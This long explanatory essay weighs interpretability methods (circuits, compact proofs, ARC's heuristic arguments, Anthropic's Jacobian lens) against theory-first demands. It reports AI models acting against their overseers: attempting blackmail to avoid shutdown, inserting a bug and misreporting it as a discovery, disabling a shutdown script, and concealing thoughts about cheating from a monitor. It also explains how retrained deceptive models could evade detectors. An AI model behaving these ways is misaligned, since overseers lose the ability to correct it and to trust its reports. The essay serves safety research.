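The monitor has to distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. An AI trained before 2024 has never seen that year in a date, so a monitor that flags every new value would stop it on January 1, 2024. Xu thinks this matters less when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. After a million clean examples, something that has never happened before should turn up in only about one case in a million, so developers could flag it without causing many false alarms. When the world changes, they need a way to tell new facts from new kinds of reasoning. Xu's example of a harmless change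 is an AI that uses the same algorithm as before to add larger numbers than it has ever seen.

Filan objected that the answer depends on how abstractly we describe the reasoning. A military AI facing its first coup has to think about things it has never thought about. If we describe its reasoning abstractly enough to say that it is still applying the same general principles, then an AI that always waits until it can take over is also doing the same thing on the day it takes over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". The method also relies on good behaviour in training. If a model has flattered its users from the beginning, flattery is part of the normal mechanism, so the monitor won't flag it.

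Mechanistic interpretability could supply some of the explanations such a monitor needs, but nobody has defined when two explanations describe the same mechanism. Mike of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He thinks the method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend) if it worked. But he says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doesn't have the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, although they have mostly put the problem aside while they work on explaining why models get a low loss.

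## Can these methods reach frontier models?

The networks that researchers understand best add two numbers or pick the largest of four. A frontier model can have a trillion weights, and each of the three approaches would face a different obstacle in scaling to that size.

### What would have to grow

Mechanistic interpretability mostly needs more human hours. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in his personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that his team's latest circuits are often simple enough to understand fully with "a day's work". At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to understand 10,000 circuits, and a large company could afford that much labor. But his team gets such simple circuits by training new models with very few connections. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary commercial model, attribution graphs gave satisfying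 insight for only about a quarter of prompts, and spending more time studying the graphs would not recover what they leave out.

A compact proof that gives a useful bound on a large language model would have to be much longer than the one Gross plans, and nobody knows how much longer. Gross's plan requires checking every pair of features. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features, which make about 450 trillion pairs. Even if each check took a million multiplications, the total would be well under a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A computer could therefore finish the checks, but the bound would probably be worthless, because structureless noise forces researchers to allow for larger errors at every layer.

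For heuristic arguments, the main cost would be building the explanation during training. ARC hopes this will cost roughly no more than training itself, so a company that spends $1 billion on a training run might spend up to another $1 billion explaining the model. That would be expensive for a safety measure, though perhaps not too expensive. But ARC can't yet fully explain a network with 432 parameters, about two billion times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, so it hasn't shown that it can keep the cost within this limit.

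Some costs also recur every time someone uses the model. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that monitoring has to be cheap, because making Gemini twice as expensive to run would double the budget Google needs for it. He has become "a big convert" to linear probes for this reason.

### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The methods researchers use on frontier models today aim for only a partial explanation. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later in the text. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

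1. They calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the current token and for later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian matrix.

2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. This averages out effects peculiar to one text and leaves a single matrix J for each layer, which describes what the activations there generally dispose the model to say.

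3. To read a list of activations h, they multiply it by J and then by W, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. Apart from some rescaling, the reading consists of the tokens with the highest scores in WJh.

For example, Opus 4.5 correctly calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as 49. Over successive layers, the top item on the list becomes 21, then 42, then 49, although the model writes only 49.

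A word could appear in the list without affecting the answer, so the researchers also intervened on the activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

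"J-space" is the researchers' name for whatever a small number of these directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether the rest mattered as much for reasoning, they located hidden steps by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They then split each step into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

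However, a model can do a lot without the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

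Other researchers can try the lens on open models through Neuronpedia, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

### Internal evidence in audits

Anthropic has also used the lens to investigate misbehaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant that read a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

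The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. A tester who treated the runs as independent could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.7%. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction. After that, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

This roughly agrees with Anthropic's pre-release audit of the same model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that subtracting a single evaluation-awareness direction in that audit raised the measured misalignment rate from 0% to about 8%. Nanda's team warns that such a direction might also contain concepts that cause bad behaviour, but doubts this happened with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also found that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading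 it to blackmail anyone. The 7% is therefore good evidence that the clean result was misleading, but it is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in a real company.

Internal readings can also help to choose between explanations of a model's past behavior. In one case from Opus 4.5's system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, an auditor gave the model invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. It might have been hiding bad news about its developer, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads.

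During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

Anthropic's researchers do not say that any of these readings determined whether a model was fit for release. The readings helped auditors interpret tests, which could indirectly affect the decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's team also contributed findings on evaluation awareness to the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, but it got them by reading transcripts from training.

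The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so a reading that contained "user", "deceive" and "operator" would not show who was deceiving whom. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

The most serious gap is that the lens can miss behaviour that has become automatic. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. Numbers do appear if someone asks how long a line is. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might also not appear in the lens. The researchers accept this and do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

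Even when there is a trace, an auditor has to recognise it. Anthropic applied the lens to the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, whose hidden objective was to exploit scoring errors. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when someone asked the model for 17 × 23, and never appeared in a normal version of the model. But the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

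### Full understanding or useful tools?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company was aiming for methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That year is now less than three months away. The blackmail experiment shows that internal methods can detect some problems that ordinary tests miss. But it is hard to see how anyone could verify that they detect most problems, since nobody knows how many a frontier model has. Researchers do know this for models with planted behaviours, and on those models, tools that read internals have so far added little.

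A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, concluded that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They blamed a basic assumption, roughly that people can understand such a complex system by working up from its small parts. Their view of the results now seems too harsh. Someone who can change a model's answer from 8 to 6 by replacing its internal representation of a spider with that of an ant has some insight into how the model got the answer. The criticism applies better to the hope of understanding everything in a model.

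A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes that case in more detail. If full understanding means that a person could answer any question about a model, it looks unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and nobody can hold it all in mind. A weaker standard would require only that a person could answer any single question given enough time. But that person would still have to examine the whole model to be certain of the answer, because structure elsewhere in the model might overturn it.

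That leaves heuristic arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about them, but mentions that real models contain "self-repair", in which some components compensate when researchers disable another. Suppose a component adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and other components add 3 points when researchers delete it. The deletion lowers the score by only 1 point, so an estimate that treated the components as unrelated would be off by 3. ARC could include this relation in an explanation after finding it. But a frontier model may contain an enormous number of such relations, and ARC's results on random networks do not show that it could find them in a trained network.

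Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse engineering for similar reasons. It also found that larger sparse autoencoders kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had left unexplained, with no sign that the remainder would disappear. The team thinks networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Almost all the progress has been on the clear structure.

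The team now chooses a concrete task that stands in for a problem it expects with future models, and tries the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team added that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

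Gao responds that using partial methods is like debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a little information, but the overall picture can be wrong. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao thinks ambitious work can be measured too. The 2022 circuit for picking Mary over John contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in its sparse models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team built these models to be easy to interpret, and neurons outside the chosen circuits are generally much harder to understand. On the strictest tests researchers can think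 of, every existing method scores zero. Gao plans to work up to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then use what his team learns on GPT-2.

Another commenter on his essay worries about developers acting on partial evidence. Many practical methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards models for hiding the signal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives this worry some experimental support. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. On tests where nobody asked, its average dishonesty score still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words like "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens readings. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22. The result is encouraging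 for training, but it also means that developers can change the lens readings. If they trained a model until its readings looked good, the readings would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

Gao and the Google DeepMind team recommend fairly similar research. Gao supports open-ended exploration but wants good feedback, and the team wants some researchers to keep pursuing full understanding. However, the team would judge that work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would use increasingly strict tests of faithfulness. A commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but believes that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

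The practical approach has the better record for the decisions developers face now. It won't provide a guarantee, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects one from interpretability or anything else. He compared such a guarantee to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

### How much could AI labour change?

AI systems can already do some of the researchers' work, including labelling features, describing attribution graphs and investigating models that contain planted behaviours. Google DeepMind lists agents' ability to carry out some investigations themselves among the field's successes, and Anthropic has tried the Jacobian lens as a tool for an automated auditor. Some supporters of ambitious interpretability place much of their hope in this kind of automation. The commenter who worried about hidden signals would call a line of research promising if it could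 produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

People would still have to check the results. Suppose an AI explains 10,000 circuits and gets 1% of them wrong. If people check 100 at random, there is about a 37% chance that they find no mistakes. They could run interventions on every circuit automatically, but if an AI chose the inputs, it could conceal a mechanism by choosing ones on which its false explanation worked.

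Proofs have an advantage here because a program can check them. Automated theorem provers could try far more strategies than the 102 that Gross and colleagues compared. But they can't find a short proof if none exists, and there may be none for much of the noise in the weights.

AI labour could help ARC invent a better estimator, but it may play only a small part in producing the explanation itself. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training it on one. If a trillion-weight model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation would let an AI of the same size read or write 45 trillion tokens, or 45 for each weight. That might be enough to study the largest structures, but to cover the whole model ARC would need a procedure more like gradient descent, which updates all the weights together without reasoning about each one in words.

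Nanda sees some hope in starting early. If developers can be fairly confident that today's systems aren't sabotaging them, they can use those systems to help check the next generation. He isn't sure this would work, and an error in one generation could affect the checks on all later ones.

Models may also learn concepts that people have no words for. Nanda describes a study in which researchers extracted a strategic idea from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, who could then apply it. He knows of no other case where people have learned superhuman knowledge from a model's internals, and says the study took a lot of work, even though chess is probably easier than most subjects.

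### Partial evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument made up of many separate claims, and OpenAI has published initial guidelines for them. Internal evidence can be very useful for refuting one of these claims. Suppose a developer claimed that Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail in fewer than 2% of situations like the one in the test. 180 runs without blackmail would support the claim. But when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of the test, it attempted blackmail 13 times, which would be a good reason to reject the claim even though nobody fully understands why it happened.

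Clean readings are weaker evidence, and how much they add depends on the other evidence in the case. Suppose interviews with a model miss 20% of hidden goals and the lens misses half. If the two fail independently, together they miss 10%. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model can report only what is in its J-space, and the lens reads the same J-space. Goals outside it could escape both methods. In the worst case, the lens would catch none of the goals that the interviews missed, and the two together would still miss 20%. A probe trained directly on the activations might be a better second check, since it isn't limited to concepts the model can put into words.

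A developer that includes a clean reading in a safety case should state how often the same method finds planted behaviours, and in what kinds of model. It should also disclose whether it used the readings during training.

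## Would theory-first researchers accept the results as principled understanding?

Theory-first researchers want more than clear interpretations of a model's internals, but they differ on what else they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a science of minds good enough to design a mind. John Wentworth wants to know which concepts any mind would form, Vanessa Kosoy wants theorems about learning algorithms, and Paul Christiano wants methods that work even in the worst case. Of these five, only Christiano works on one of the three approaches.

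### The Deep Blue standard

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall urging a large foundation a decade ago to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. They would still give that advice, but they guess that the field is only between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be.

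They use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as a comparison. Its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, and that it meant nothing else, and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. Labelling a feature "Texas" falls well short of this, because the label identifies what the feature is related to but not what else it does.

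Theory-first researchers were impressed by one demonstration, which involved a small language model that kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded what kinds of text activated each position in the model and trained another AI to summarise the results. Some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. But he added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that nobody had come any closer to knowing how these models hold a conversation.

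Soares has suggested what real understanding would look like from outside. Researchers would hand-write small programs, which nobody could write before, that do parts of what trained AIs do. They would also predict strange failures in advance. Several teams with these abilities would then have competing theories of how an AI's thinking changes as it grows.

The Alignment Research Center understood its ten-parameter network well enough to write a version that never makes the trained network's rare mistakes. Its hand-built version of the 32-parameter network is 99.99% accurate, also better than the original. But any programmer could already write code to compare two or three numbers, so these results don't pass the harder part of Soares's test.

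### What to do when the alarm goes off

*AGI Ruin* argues that even if interpretability worked well enough to catch a model planning to deceive its developers, this would not show anyone how to build a more powerful model that has no such plans. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another part of the book's supplement, illustrates the problem using the example of the Titan, a tourist submersible whose operator relied on sensors to monitor its carbon-fibre hull. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and the Titan imploded the following June, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature theory of such hulls would have told the operator which readings were dangerous.

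AI developers are also tempted to train the model until the alarm stops. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* warns that this may teach the model to hide its thoughts from the detector instead of changing them. *AGI Ruin* says that such training pushes partly towards better thoughts and partly towards thoughts that are harder to detect.

How developers use a deception detector greatly affects how many deceptive models remain. Suppose they train 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 80 of the deceptive ones and none of the others. If they discard the flagged models, 20 of the remaining 920 are deceptive, or about 2%. If they instead retrain the flagged models until the detector stops flagging them, perhaps 24 become honest and 56 learn to evade it. Then 76 of the 1,000 models are deceptive, and the detector can't find any of them.

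Discarding models is much safer, but it works only if honest models are reasonably common. If 990 of the 1,000 were deceptive, the same detector would miss 198 of them and pass the 10 honest models, so about 95% of the models that passed would be deceptive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature AI would have different preferences from its operators and would gain by subverting those operators, so they expect deceptive models to be about this common. Someone who expects most models to be honest can reasonably trust a detector more, as long as nobody trains against it.

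There is some evidence that models learn to hide their thoughts. According to *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, OpenAI tried to train a model not to have thoughts about cheating, and the model learned to conceal them while continuing to cheat. That experiment concerned thoughts the model wrote out. Internal activations may be harder to disguise, but assuming so would be rash, since gradient descent can change them too.

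*Deep Deceptiveness* describes a way for training to fail even if the detector recognises every thought that looks deceptive. As an AI learns more general ways of thinking, they can combine to exploit the usefulness of deception, although none looks deceptive by itself. For example, a model might learn to work around obstacles and, separately, to leave out details that slow approval of its work. This is a problem for methods that inspect one feature or circuit at a time. An estimate of how often the model causes a catastrophe would in principle avoid this problem, because it covers what all the parts do together. But ARC would also train models to lower that estimate, so it would still need a catastrophe detector that the model couldn't fool.

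### Concepts that any mind would use

Wentworth's approach in *The Plan − 2025 Update* is to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to make interpretability reliable, and then find a good goal among an AI's own concepts and point the AI at it. *The Plan − 2023 Version* calls this a "median happy trajectory", one of many he has in mind.

He starts from the idea that some concepts are natural because of how the world works. In a box of gas, every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only the energy, volume and number of molecules help an observer predict the gas. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use these same quantities.

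Wentworth's main mathematical tool is the natural latent, a quantity you can work out from different parts of a system separately. Once you know it, the parts give no further information about one another. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times. You can estimate the coin's bias to within a few percentage points from either half of the tosses, and once you know the bias, no toss helps you predict another. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent of the tosses.

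If AIs formed such concepts, researchers would know what to look for inside a network and could expect to find it in later networks too. Wentworth would therefore like to use interpretability to study networks of several designs, trained on data from the physical world, and look for shared laws about how they come to represent patterns in the data. But he considers most existing interpretability research "not particularly relevant" to this question, and says that this part of his work is still largely unresolved.

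An earlier post of his, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, explains how he would use good interpretability tools if he had them.

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to aim at, such as what the user intends.

2. Find the general-purpose search process that the AI uses to work out how to achieve things.

3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This goes further than the Sokoban work, in which researchers changed the agent's route to a target but not its goal. Wentworth admits that somebody would still have to choose the right target, and that he wouldn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

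Commenters doubted that an AI would contain a search process that anyone could redirect. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves quickly because it uses shortcuts for judging who is winning, and those shortcuts would be useless if its goal were to collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered a similar objection by pointing out that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. Another commenter preferred schemes that work with weak tools. Two AIs in a debate could point to fragments of each other's thoughts, whereas redirecting a search requires finding all of it.

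The objections to natural abstraction are more basic. One reader of the 2025 update thinks concepts such as love and humour depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI may have no natural version of them to aim at. The same reader accuses Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon saw in the followers of Aristotle. This worry seems fair because gases and coins are much tidier than human values, but it doesn't refute any of the mathematics.

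### Theorems and worst cases

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn. A typical result in learning theory is a regret bound, which limits how much worse an agent does than the best strategy it could have followed. If the agent's total regret over T steps is at most C√T, its average regret per step is at most C/√T. With C = 1, this bound on the average is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

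A bound like this covers every environment that meets the theorem's assumptions, including ones the agent has never encountered. But an ordinary regret bound usually assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which the first critical try rules out. Kosoy has therefore studied agents that can consult a human adviser before doing something irreversible.

The theory mostly concerns idealised agents, so it doesn't depend on interpreting trained networks. A compact proof has the mathematical form she is looking for, but it covers one trained network on one task. To meet her demand, researchers would presumably need a theorem about a training method, with a definition of safety in it and assumptions that real systems satisfy.

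Christiano judges a method by looking for a plausible story in which training goes ahead as planned and the method still fails, and he revises the method until he can't find one. A method that relies on networks having readable features fails this test, because it is easy to imagine a network that doesn't have them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar plan to build explanations during training. Its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle has to hold for every training algorithm, so ARC can't assume that training produces tidy networks. But the accuracy is averaged over the random choices made in training, so the estimator could still misjudge a model from one unlucky run.

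This demand is the easiest of the four to compare with results. ARC would meet much of it by matching sampling on many kinds of trained networks, using explanations that a program built during training.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't require that people can read its explanations. It calls its aim "full, algorithmic understanding" and concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its work.

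Whether this counts as understanding depends on what people want it for. A comment on Wentworth's 2025 update gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because too many interactions between molecules are involved. Chemists can get the right number by simulating the molecules. They understand the simulation program, and textbooks explain it, but no textbook follows the individual interactions that produce the last two degrees. Another commenter thought rougher reasoning might at least explain why the freezing point is −98°C and not −108°C.

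ARC's estimator would be like the simulation program. People would understand the estimator and the argument for its accuracy, but not the explanation it reads. An empirical researcher could accept that as long as the estimates agree with tests. Christiano could accept it too, because his worst-case demand doesn't require anyone to read the explanation. *AGI Ruin* predicts that an AI's concepts will be too alien to translate well into human thought. If so, a method that needs readable concepts will stop working on the models that matter most, which may even count in favour of ARC's approach.

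Wentworth has more reason to object. He needs to look through an AI's concepts and choose one, which he can't do with an unreadable file. He also expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even if AIs do much of the research, because people will have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what drives a mind and how that will change, and they can't learn either from a single probability.

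If an explanation is unreadable, people can learn from it only by putting questions to the estimator. They would miss any kind of harm that nobody thought to ask about, even if the estimates were excellent, whereas someone reading a clear explanation might notice it.

### One network or its successors

A complete explanation of today's model may give researchers little information about next year's. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for theories of "exactly what will change as the AI gets a little smarter". Such theories could be hard to develop, since the modular addition networks can learn different mechanisms for computing the same sum under different training settings.

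Interpretability researchers reply that their best findings are general, closer to laws than to descriptions of one model. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives superposition and induction heads as examples. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, the head can help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

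They also appeal to history. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* argues that chemistry emerged after centuries of failure, when people had better equipment and began to study materials systematically. Astronomy is perhaps a clearer case of measurement coming before theory. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, Kepler worked out from those records that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Carnot worked out the limits on their efficiency.

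This history counts against Wentworth's view that engineering usually works well only where people already have solid theory. But the theorists have the strong reply that engineers could learn from exploded boilers and sunken early submarines, and a failed first critical try would not allow this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that alchemists in the year 1100 had plenty of plans for making gold, all of which were going to fail. The historical cases show that careful measurement can lead to a theory, but they give no reason to think that researchers will have the theory before they need it.

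It is also unclear how mature interpretability is as a science. Asimov Press' *What Makes a Mature Science* suggests that a mature science can name its basic entities and the rules they follow. By that standard, it considers chemistry mature, biology partly mature, and psychology barely started. Features and circuits are candidates for the basic entities of a neural network, but interpretability still looks more like psychology than chemistry, because researchers can find interpretable features in random networks and thousands of circuits for one simple task.

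Theory-first researchers don't have the mature theory either. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the matter, but the complaint has some force. If nobody can yet predict how an AI's thinking will change as it becomes more capable, that should also limit anyone's confidence that it will change for the worse.

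ARC's approach would be general because the same algorithms would produce and use explanations for different networks, although each network would need its own explanation. ARC even considers a single estimator for all programs that stop within a million steps. Given suitable advice, it would handle every network architecture whose calculations fit within that limit. It would cover a successor network as soon as somebody trained and explained it, but developers couldn't use it beforehand to decide whether to start the training.

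### Understanding that arrives late

*AGI Ruin* describes a scenario in which DeepMind discovers a dangerous plan inside a model and refuses to run the model, but Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later. The discovery delays the disaster, but the delay helps only if people use it to find a way to build a safe system or to reach an agreement that nobody will build a dangerous one.

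Empirical researchers expect more from understanding a finished model. Amodei writes that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and set limits on the range of possible errors. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts expects deep causal theories to lead to new techniques and products, as they have in other sciences, and rejects the idea that interpretability can only analyse. In the Transluce repair, a small example, researchers found the cause of an error in a finished model and removed it.

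Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such repairs fall far short of what would be needed. Experts could examine the wreck of the Titan and establish why it failed. But they think that if a superintelligence killed everyone and humanity somehow went back to the week before, experts still wouldn't know what the AI had been thinking. Soares also worries that anyone who understands how a network works will notice where it is inefficient, and may make it more powerful well before they can make it safe.

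Wentworth and ARC both try to address problems during training rather than after it, when it may be too late. Wentworth would probably redirect the search repeatedly as it formed, so that a misaligned AI never had time to develop. ARC would update its explanation as the weights changed, so that developers could stop a run when the estimated risk rose. This is better than inspecting only the finished model, provided the methods work on half-trained models and the developers are willing to stop. Even then, the developers would know only that the run had gone wrong. They would still need to find out what in the training had caused the problem before they could prevent it in the next run.

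### Who would count what

The entries for Christiano are based mainly on what he and ARC have written. The others are inferences from each researcher's stated aims. An estimate is "successful" here if it matches sampling on trained networks.

| | Verified circuit | Compact proof | Successful mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A welcome but very small step towards a science of minds | Knowledge of one network, with little about its successors | A much better alarm, but no design for a safe system |
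| Wentworth | Useful data if the same structure appears in other networks | Of little use unless it reveals concepts that other minds share | A measurement that doesn't help him to choose a goal |
| Kosoy | A hint about what a realistic theory should assume | The right form of argument, applied to one network instead of a learning algorithm | An experimental result that still needs a theorem |
| Christiano | A warm-up for explanations that a program can find | A sound guarantee, but too strict for large networks | A large part of what he is looking for, if it holds however the network was trained |
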